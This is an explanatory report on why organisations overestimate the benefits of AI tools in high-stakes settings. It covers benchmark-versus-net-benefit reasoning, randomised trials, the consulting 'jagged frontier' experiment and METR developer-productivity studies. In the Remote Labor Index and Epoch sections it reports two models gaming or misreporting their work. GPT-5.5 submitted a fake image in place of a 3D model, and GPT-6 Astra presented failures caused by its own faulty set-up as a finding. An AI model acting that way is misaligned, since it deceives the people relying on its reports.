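# Overestimated benefits and the premature deployment of AI in high-stakes settings

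## What does it mean to overestimate the benefit of an AI system?

The benefit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the improvement it brings over what would have happened without it. An organisation overestimates the benefit when it expects a larger improvement than the system delivers. Such expectations lie behind many current decisions to adopt large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, summarise records, write code and draft letters or rulings. A shop that expects too much of a chatbot loses some money, but a hospital or welfare office that makes the same mistake can seriously harm people. It may accept risks it would otherwise have investigated, because the expected gain seemed to justify them.

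A high-stakes setting is a use in which an error can make someone lose their life, health, liberty, livelihood or legal rights. The stakes depend on the use rather than the model, so a language model that is harmless when it drafts a party invitation is dangerous when it recommends a drug dose. Governments use similar definitions. In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, labels AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights, health, safety or access to things like housing and credit. The label can apply even when a human oversees the decision. The European Union has a comparable "high-risk" category, but lawmakers postponed its rules in 2026. The rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive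 uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing on the law.

Deployment means using a system on real cases. Deployments vary in size, and Vought's memorandum exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from most of the safeguards it requires for routine use, including testing before deployment.

### A difference, not a score

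Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 disability claims a month. A vendor offers a language model that reads each file and recommends a decision. The vendor reports that the model got 94% of a set of past claims right. The office's caseworkers get 90% right on their own, so the manager expects 40 more correct decisions a month.

In use, the caseworkers reject some good recommendations and accept some bad ones, and they make 915 correct decisions. They also spend five minutes per claim checking the model's reasoning, about 83 hours a month. If they had spent those hours on second reviews of difficult files, they would have caught ten more errors without any AI.

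| Arrangement | Correct decisions per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 900 |
| Model alone, on the vendor's test | 940 |
| Caseworkers with the model | 915 |
| Caseworkers alone, with the checking hours spent on second reviews | 910 |

The net benefit is the improvement over what would have happened without the tool, minus the losses from using and checking it. In this example, it is five claims a month. The benefit estimate is the figure or belief behind the decision to deploy, which here is the manager's 40. The vendor's 94% is correct, but it doesn't measure the net benefit.

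Official guidance already requires the right measure of benefit, at least on paper. Vought tells agencies to state the expected benefit of a high-impact use "as compared to existing agency processes". *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) similarly defines the utility of an AI system as a person's capability after using it minus a reference level of capability. The reference can be either what the person could do before ever using the system or what the person can do unaided at the same moment. Comparing people with their former selves credits the system with progress they might have made alone, since people improve with practice anyway.

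Suppose the manager rolls the model out to every team, although a two-month trial in half of them would have exposed the error cheaply. This would be premature deployment, which means using a system at scale before running a test that was feasible and, given an accurate estimate of the benefit, worth running. Deployment can be premature even if nothing goes wrong. One concern is unexamined risks, which are possible harms whose likelihood or size nobody has measured in the setting of use. For example, the model's bad recommendations may mostly affect claimants with rare illnesses. A manager who expects 40 extra correct decisions may feel able to accept that possibility, but would have more reason to investigate it if they expected only five.

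### From score to outcome

The benefit of an AI system can be assessed at four successive stages: the vendor's score for the tool, the performance of a person using it, the quality of the organisation's decisions, and the outcome for the people affected. A gain at one stage can shrink or become a loss at the next.

Radiologists have long had a formal version of this chain, a hierarchy for judging medical imaging that Fryback and Thornbury published in 1991. Its levels start with technical reliability and the accuracy of the test alone, then move to the doctor's diagnosis, the choice of treatment, the patient's health and the cost to society. *Beyond Accuracy*, an article on tests for infectious disease, repeats the original point that each level is necessary but none is sufficient. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) used the hierarchy to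 sort the published evidence for 173 AI products on the European market in March 2023. They found no peer-reviewed evidence for 34% of the products, evidence only on the two lowest levels for another 35%, and evidence on a higher level for 31%. The 31% overstates the evidence of benefit to patients, because it includes products whose studies assessed the radiologist's diagnosis but not patients' health. Manufacturers also give European certifiers clinical evidence that the public cannot see, so a missing paper does not prove a missing benefit. But a hospital that relied on the published record had to assume much of the chain.

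A benchmark score can overstate what an AI system can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that many models may have been trained on the questions later used to test them, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Scores can also be too high without such a leak. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, three of the strongest models would have scored 64 on the cases they could see while working, against 48 on hidden cases. Across the agents tested, the models themselves forecast a gap of only 5.5 points. On five tasks whose visible and hidden cases were of the same kind, the visible score was at most 3.1 points too high. The gap was larger where the hidden cases tested something new, as the cases of real clients and patients tend to do.

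Bengio and colleagues cite research in which a model's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how well people and the model performed together. One reason is the "jagged frontier" of AI ability, meaning that a model can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks equally hard to people. Another is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses judged ten past intensive-care cases with and without AI predictions. Compared with working unaided, they did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. In a ward where the AI is usually right, averaging such results could show a solid gain and hide the dangerous cases.

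Better judgement is a benefit only if it changes a decision and that decision changes an outcome. A more accurate diagnosis does not help a patient who would have received the same treatment anyway. Similarly, if an appeals panel already overturns most wrong refusals, many of the claimants the model helps would have received their money without it, only later. Researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, which is a more accessible measure, such as a test score or the quality of a doctor's notes, used in place of the result that matters. Its value depends on how reliably improving it leads to better decisions and outcomes.

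The benefits of an AI system may hold in one place and not in another. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* therefore adds a final level of assessment for the effect in one's own hospital. Benefits may also weaken with time if people lose the unaided skills they need to check the tool (deskilling). Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which strong test results did not translate into real usefulness. They chose cases that others had already documented, so the collection shows that the problem is widespread across fields but not how often it occurs.

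### How studies measure the difference

Researchers can't observe the same month both with and without the tool, so they look for a substitute. The simplest is a before-and-after study. The benefits office would compare its accuracy in spring, before it adopted the model, with its accuracy in autumn. But if it also introduced a clearer claim form in the summer, the form may have caused any improvement.

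In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool. Any other differences between the two groups are due to luck, so a difference in results that is too large to be luck comes from the tool. Some trials have to randomise whole groups, such as wards, clinics or schools, and these are called cluster-randomised trials. *Preventing Bias in Cluster Randomised Trials* gives two reasons for this design: it suits changes that an organisation makes as a unit, and it prevents contamination, as when a caseworker with the model passes its advice to a colleague without it. Cluster-randomised trials need more people, because people in the same clinic resemble one another and so each extra person adds less information.

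Not everyone who receives a tool uses it. Careful researchers therefore compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who never opened the program, an approach called "intention to treat". Comparing users with non-users would bring back the bias that randomisation removed, since the keenest staff may be both the most likely to try the tool and the best at the job. The result measures the effect of offering the tool, which is usually what a manager decides, but it can understate the effect on those who use it.

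Chance affects every trial result. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated trials. If the benefits office measured a gain of 1.5 percentage points with an interval from −1 to 4, its data would be consistent with both a small harm and the vendor's promise.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. *Randomised superiority trial evaluating an online transdiagnostic emotion regulation treatment for adolescents*, for example, calculated that 350 participants would give more than 80% power for the assumed effect, then raised the number to 388 to allow for dropouts. The number needed depends heavily on the effect assumed. For 80% power, the benefits office needs about 720 claims in each group to detect a rise from 90% to 94%,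 but about 5,850 to detect the true rise to 91.5%. An inflated estimate can therefore lead to a trial far too small to correct it, and a finding of "no significant difference" from such a trial is weak evidence either way. Detecting rare, severe errors requires even larger trials.

Randomisation does not protect against selective reporting. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a widely used standard for reporting trials, cites a comparison of 102 trials with their original plans, which found that 62% had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure. The guide also recommends that researchers describe where a trial took place and whom it admitted, because a result from expert centres may not hold in ordinary ones.

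### Three claims that need separate evidence

The concern about overestimated benefits combines three claims: organisations overestimate the benefits of AI, the overestimates change their decisions, and those changes cause harm. Either of the first two claims can be true while the next is false.

Showing overestimation requires a forecast and a measured effect for the same use. The benefits office has both, a forecast of 40 claims and a measured effect of five. The error changed the decision only if the manager would have decided differently with the right number. If the model costs almost nothing, the manager might have bought it for five claims too, and organisations also adopt tools to save money or because a competitor has. Evidence that an error changed a decision has to come from records of how people decided, or from experiments that give decision-makers different estimates. Showing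 harm requires another comparison, between what happened to claimants and what would have happened had the office waited or declined. An office that deployed too early may have been lucky and harmed no one. Harm can also follow from a decision based on an accurate estimate, in which case overestimation did not cause it.

### Reading trials of older models

By late 2026 the leading models work as agents that carry out long series of steps on their own. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have largely solved many benchmarks that were hard in 2025, though their performance remains uneven. Most of the randomised evidence is about earlier models.

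Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the delay between a model's release and a study's publication across 11,628 medical publications. Among those that named a model, the average delay grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026. The median randomised trial tested a model 21 months old, and 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the delay in trials more to the choice of model than to the slowness of trials, because trials of families still in development lagged no more than other studies did, though that comparison rests on only 22 trials. Half of the randomised trials did not specify which version they had tested.

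In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers from several fields and found that the median paper tested a model that was already behind the best available at the time of testing. They estimate that about half of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general. They did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change.

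Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, proposes that accuracy figures, rankings and statements about what AI can or cannot do date quickly, while findings about trust, learning and the organisation of work often last longer. The proposal is plausible but untested, and Iacono acknowledges that findings about people also depend partly on the model they are using. For example, staff who see an error every day may check more carefully than staff who see one a month. Study design also limits such findings. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reported experiments on GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which had been superseded by the time it appeared in November. But its participants also had only five short conversations in one sitting, and the experiments could not show whether people would judge the advice better with more at stake, which testing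 a newer model would not have resolved.

A trial in which a 2024 model brought no gain does not show that a 2026 model brings none. It can still show that a forecast for the 2024 model was too high, if the forecast and the trial concerned the same system. A vendor who answers a disappointing trial by pointing to a newer version may well be right that it is better, but its net benefit is unknown until someone measures it.

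## How much do language models improve professional work, and where do they make it worse?

Much of the best-known evidence on language models at work comes from offices where mistakes rarely endanger anyone. The benefit in those offices varied greatly across tasks and workers. Hospitals and courts that buy language models face the same variation with more at stake.

### The consulting experiment

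In 2023 the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group let researchers run a randomised experiment on 758 of its consultants. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which introduced the term "jagged frontier". The study first circulated as a working paper in September 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026.

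Each consultant first did a task without AI to measure their skill. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue without AI, with GPT-4 (the most capable model available at the time), or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. The consultants had reason to try hard because the firm commended the top fifth to their supervisors, and the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted towards their annual bonus.

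About half of the consultants, 385 people, developed a new shoe for a neglected market. This involved 18 tasks, such as listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments, drafting a press release and writing a memo to inspire employees. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce good work on such tasks from simple instructions. Business students then rated the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

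The other 373 consultants advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of figures. Details in the interviews pointed to a different answer from the one that seemed clear from the spreadsheet. GPT-4 got the answer wrong when it received the same instructions and files.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
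|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe tasks** | | | |
| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Quality rating (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Coherence rating (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the shoe tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and earned ratings about 32% higher. They were 19 percentage points less likely to give the right answer on the brand case.

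Training did not solve the problem. It slightly improved the quality of the shoe work, but the trained group did worse on the brand case than the group that had GPT-4 without training. The evidence for that second difference is statistically weak, because chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time if training had no effect.

The wrong answers were also persuasive. Graders who did not know the correct brand rated how clear and well supported each recommendation was. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it. Their wrong recommendations scored above the average correct recommendation from an unaided consultant. The estimate is rough, because only about 20 unaided consultants got the case wrong. But a manager who reads a report without redoing the analysis is in much the same position as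 those graders.

### What a firm would learn from half of the experiment

If a firm had tested GPT-4 only on the shoe tasks, it would have seen gains in creativity, analysis, writing and persuasion. Because eighteen tasks look like a broad test, it might reasonably have concluded that GPT-4 helps with consulting in general. The firm would have had no reason from its pilot to treat the brand case differently. That case was also part of consultants' ordinary work, and the researchers designed it to be about as complex as the shoe project.

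A pilot that included the brand case could still have missed the harm if the firm measured only speed and colleagues' ratings of the reports. Both would have improved, because the consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner and wrote more convincingly. The ratings were a surrogate outcome, and they rose even though the recommendations were correct less often. The firm would have found the harm only by checking the recommendations against a known right answer.

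How much the mistake matters depends on how often such cases come up. If 100 of a firm's 1,000 yearly assignments resembled the brand case, unaided consultants would get about 16 of them wrong and consultants with GPT-4 about 35. The firm might accept 19 more bad recommendations in return for faster and better work on the other 900, but it could only make that choice if it knew about them.

The figure of 100 is invented, because the experiment can't supply a real one. Dell'Acqua and colleagues revised and retested the brand case several times to make sure GPT-4 would struggle with it. A task selected this way can show that AI sometimes makes skilled people worse at work they know well, but not how often, so the 19-point loss is not an estimate of the average harm on difficult tasks. The researchers also chose the shoe tasks because GPT-4 did well on them, so the 12%, 25% and 32% gains don't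 describe an average week of consulting either. To measure its own average, a firm would have to test tasks drawn at random from its own work.

The shoe tasks required ideas and prose with no single right answer, whereas the brand case required a decision that was either right or wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI improved content creation more than decision-making. The contrast between the two halves of the experiment may therefore partly reflect the kind of work, rather than an unpredictable boundary between similar tasks. This would make the frontier easier to anticipate, but it isn't reassuring for high-stakes settings, where the important step is often a decision, such as whether to discharge a patient or refuse a claim.

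GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and a current one might solve the brand case easily. The finding about how people used the AI is more likely to last. Well-paid professionals with a bonus at stake were free to ignore the AI, but they accepted a wrong answer that most of them would have avoided alone.

### Who gains

Results also varied between workers. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that performance on the shoe tasks improved by 31% for consultants who had scored in the lower half on the first task and by 11% for those in the upper half. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because they compare a first task done without AI with later tasks done with it. Some consultants scored in the lower half because they did worse than usual on the first task, and they would have improved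 on the next one without any help (regression to the mean).

A larger study, of people in ordinary jobs, found a similar pattern. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond examined 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. This let them compare workers who had the assistant with workers still waiting for it. That design is weaker than randomisation but much better than a simple before-and-after comparison. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems workers resolved per hour by 15% on average. An earlier version of the study found about 14%, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

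Newer and less skilled workers received most of the gain. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review that covers the earlier version, reports that the assistant did little for the most skilled and experienced workers. The likely reason is that it passed on the best workers' habits to everyone else. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes the study's evidence as consistent with this explanation. If so, the best workers had little to learn from the assistant.

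The 15% therefore depends on the company's mix of staff. Suppose novices gain 30% and experienced workers gain nothing. A company where half the staff are novices gains 15% on average. A company where one worker in ten is a novice gains 3%, which may not cover the licence fee and the time spent setting up the tool. If the second company uses the first one's average to estimate its own gain, the estimate will be five times too high, even though nobody has misreported anything. A hospital department of senior specialists is likely to resemble the second company.

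A buyer can't assume that novices gain from AI and experts don't. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe a study of small entrepreneurs in Kenya in which the stronger performers benefited from AI advice, the weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed it, and the average effect was nil. This may be because a support worker can usually use a suggested reply as it stands, whereas an entrepreneur has to judge which suggestions suit the business. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues also describe an experiment with law school exams in which the weakest students gained enormously and the strongest did worse with AI than without it. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, AI tools slowed down experienced software developers.

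*Generative AI in Action* reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. The AI improved staff's interactions with customers but not the rate at which staff resolved customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the best performers. A company that judged the tool by the quality of conversations would have overestimated its benefits, and one that gave it to its best staff first would have started with the people it was most likely to harm.

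### Is the unevenness disappearing?

These studies mostly tested models from 2023 or earlier, and AI has improved greatly since, so the weaknesses they found may have disappeared or shifted to other tasks.

The strongest sign of improvement comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects from start to finish. Mazeika, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced it because high scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning revealed little about economic value. The index has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis (新智元, *AI打工大排行*, 2026, a Chinese news report). The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

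In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%, but within a year that result was no longer a good reason to dismiss AI agents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were about 21%.

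Better models explain only part of the rise. The Decoder reported that in the July round, the evaluators gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project and the other models up to $50, according to 新智元. A buyer who runs the same model with fewer tools and less money should expect a lower rate.

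Across the index's projects, the ones that take people longer were not consistently harder for AI, as they tend to be in programming alone. A manager therefore can't identify the safe projects by picking the short ones. The evaluators also couldn't save money by letting AI models do the grading. 新智元 reports that automated graders, calibrated on older models, overestimated the automation rate of GPT-5.5 almost threefold and that of Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model itself. An organisation that uses AI to measure the benefit of AI may overestimate it in the same way.

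The automation rate doesn't measure net benefit. It counts a nearly finished project as a failure, even if a person might complete it in an hour, and it leaves out the effort of checking which projects succeeded. At a rate of 41.3%, a client who commissions 100 projects would receive about 59 that fall short of professional quality and would have to identify them.

Staff at the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and marked the results against the standard for a human employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October 2026 round met 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it, and the models may have met the easier requirements first, so the 65% does not measure how much of the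 work was done.

In a failure that resembles the brand case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have been misled about the models' abilities, without knowing that the set-up was faulty.

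*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models in November, including newer ones, and again none met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index would not have helped a buyer choose between them. Epoch's staff set the standard and marked the work themselves, so other employers might be easier or harder to satisfy.

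Some of the models' weak spots have disappeared. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, was once advertised as a test on which ordinary people still beat the best models. That claim is now crossed out on its website, though the human score came from only nine people.

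The boundary also differs between models. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). According to Mowshowitz (2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), Ethan Mollick, who helped run the consulting experiment, has described Fable 5.2 as "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. Models have improved a great deal, but their abilities are still uneven, and an organisation that has learned where one model fails has to learn this again when it switches to another.

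### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models for weaknesses using 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so a model that understands the task should get all four right.

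On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required them to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers.

Much of the drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). A rate of 96% gives 85%. The measured average is close to these figures, which suggests that the errors were scattered over many families rather than concentrated in a few that the models consistently failed. Consistent with this, the top models succeeded at least once in four attempts in every family, so they had the ability but used it unreliably.

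If a model fails at a few per cent of everything it does, somebody has to check all of its work, whereas an organisation could give a task the model always failed at, such as counting mugs, to someone else.

Like the brand case, these questions were selected. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from mid-2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reliability on ordinary easy questions is therefore presumably higher than 86%. Even so, the most advanced models of late 2026 still make mistakes that would surprise the people relying on them.

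### Why the floor matters more when errors are costly

Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's ceiling, the hardest work it can do at least some of the time, from its floor, the work it does correctly every time. Most benchmarks measure the ceiling. That is roughly the right measure for a team inventing shoes, which can keep the best of ten ideas and discard the rest. A benefits office needs to know the floor, because every case it handles badly affects a claimant.

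A simple formula separates the two situations. The net benefit per case is

$$s - v - e \times u \times c$$

where *s* is the value of what the tool saves, *v* is the verification cost (the cost of checking its work), *e* is the share of cases in which it introduces an error that people would not have made, *u* is the share of those errors that the checkers miss, and *c* is the cost of a missed error.

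Suppose a benefits office uses a model to summarise the medical evidence in each claim. Each summary saves $12 of staff time and costs $4 to check. The model introduces a serious error into 2% of the summaries, and staff miss half of those errors. An advertising agency uses the same model on its own documents, with the same savings, checking costs and error rates. A missed error costs the agency $20 in embarrassment and rework. In the benefits office, one leads to a wrongful refusal that costs the claimant and the office $1,000.

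| | Saving | Checking | Expected cost of missed errors | Net benefit per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising agency | $12 | $4 | $0.20 | $7.80 |
| Benefits office, 2% errors | $12 | $4 | $10.00 | −$2.00 |
| Benefits office, 0.5% errors | $12 | $4 | $2.50 | $5.50 |

The error rate hardly matters for the agency, but reducing it from 2% to 0.5% turns a loss into a gain for the benefits office. A new model that can prove theorems is worth no more to the office unless it makes fewer mistakes in summaries. An office that relies on news of the model's most impressive achievements will therefore misjudge the model's benefit more than the agency will.

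People make mistakes too, including the 16% of unaided consultants who chose the wrong brand, so a model that makes fewer can be worth using even if its mistakes look absurd. The formula therefore includes only the errors the tool adds. If the tool prevents more errors than it adds, *e* is negative and the last term becomes a benefit, which is largest where errors do the most harm.

A model's best performance can matter in high-stakes work too, if a correct answer is easy to confirm. A model that occasionally suggests a rare disease no doctor had considered could be valuable if a cheap blood test can confirm or rule it out. Users can also improve a model's worst performance. Because the top models succeeded at least once in every family of questions, an office that asked the same question several times and compared the answers might catch many of the lapses, though this would take more computing.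 Users can also let a model reason for longer, but Kelly and colleagues found that this helped much less with images than with text, so an office that works from scanned forms would gain less from it than one that works from typed forms.

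## Can users and sellers tell how much an AI tool helps?

An organisation that has not tested an AI tool can ask the tool's users and its seller how much it helps, but researchers who compared such estimates with measurements have often found large errors. The perception gap is the difference between the gain people believe they get from a tool and the measured gain. If the gap is large enough, people may recommend a tool that makes them slower.

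### The METR developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the average project had more than a million lines of code.

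Each programmer listed real tasks from the project, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A computer then randomly assigned each task, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks in total, of about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

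The programmers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. After the study, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. METR also offered to pay 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts for accurate predictions of the result, and their forecasts were even further off than the programmers'.

| A task that takes 100 minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
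|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The programmers believed AI had cut their task times by 20%, but the measured times were 19% longer with it, a gap of 39 percentage points. The programmers had reported the time for each task themselves, so their overall impression contradicted their own records.

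The programmers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it), so they could tell long tasks from short ones. The effect of AI is harder to judge, because nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions. A programmer who finishes a task in two hours with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it.

Becker and colleagues used screen recordings and interviews to look for reasons the work took longer. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could add little to their knowledge, while it lacked their unwritten knowledge of how the code should work. The trial was too small to test these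 explanations separately, so Becker and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been slight. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) re-analysed the public data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the average is defined. The figure was 34% without a correction for the AI tasks being slightly harder by chance. None of these methods found that AI saved time overall. Because the programmers did each task only once, the data can't show which tasks AI helped with. Lijo calculates that it could have helped with anywhere from 3% to 82% of them.

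Becker and colleagues point out that their results are compatible with AI saving programmers a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code, so the trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general.

### The 2026 update

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the estimates in February.

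| Group | Change in time when programmers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means the work took less time. METR's update calls the second result a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both later estimates suggest that the work took less time, but both intervals include zero.

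METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because some programmers and tasks were missing from the study. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, so it was unclear how much time to count towards each task.

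The programmers who expected the most from AI, and the tasks on which they expected it to help most, were missing from METR's data. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the time AI saved, and that AI probably sped up programmers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. It considers the data very weak evidence of how much more.

This reasoning relies partly on programmers' expectations, which were badly wrong in the first trial. But the new data suggest that the expectations were somewhat informative. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a saving of 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger, so the true difference may be smaller. The estimated overall saving was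 6%, but it rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half of the relevant tasks and programmers were missing from the data and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases observed.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people take on extra tasks when AI makes them quick to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but if the chart hardly matters to the project, it would not have been worth a week of work.

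METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The survey didn't measure anyone's actual output, so it can't show how far off the typical answer was.

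*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports much smaller gains from a survey of the wider workforce. People who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%. About half reported saving almost no time, and a few reported saving more than 20%.

### When users underestimated the benefit

An early trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types, found the opposite error. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server as fast as possible, and paid them more for finishing sooner. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The confidence interval for the reduction was wide, from 21% to 89%, and the averages cover only the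 35 people in each group who finished.

Afterwards, the Copilot users estimated that the tool had made them 35% more productive, which was too low. A 35% increase in productivity reduces the time needed by 26%, less than half of the measured saving, so the underestimate is larger than it appears when 35% is compared directly with that saving.

The programmers without Copilot also guessed 35% on average, though they had not used it in the experiment and had only watched a one-minute video about it. If the users had drawn on their experience of the tool, the two groups' estimates would probably have differed. Their agreement suggests that both groups relied on a general impression of what such a tool can do. This impression was too pessimistic for a standard exercise in 2022, and a similar one may have been too optimistic for complex projects in 2025.

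### Effort and time

People may overestimate the time AI saves them partly because the work feels easier. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared expected and actual time savings on short everyday tasks, such as adding two numbers or summarising a paragraph. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them after being randomly assigned to work with or without a chatbot. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, small enough to be due to chance.

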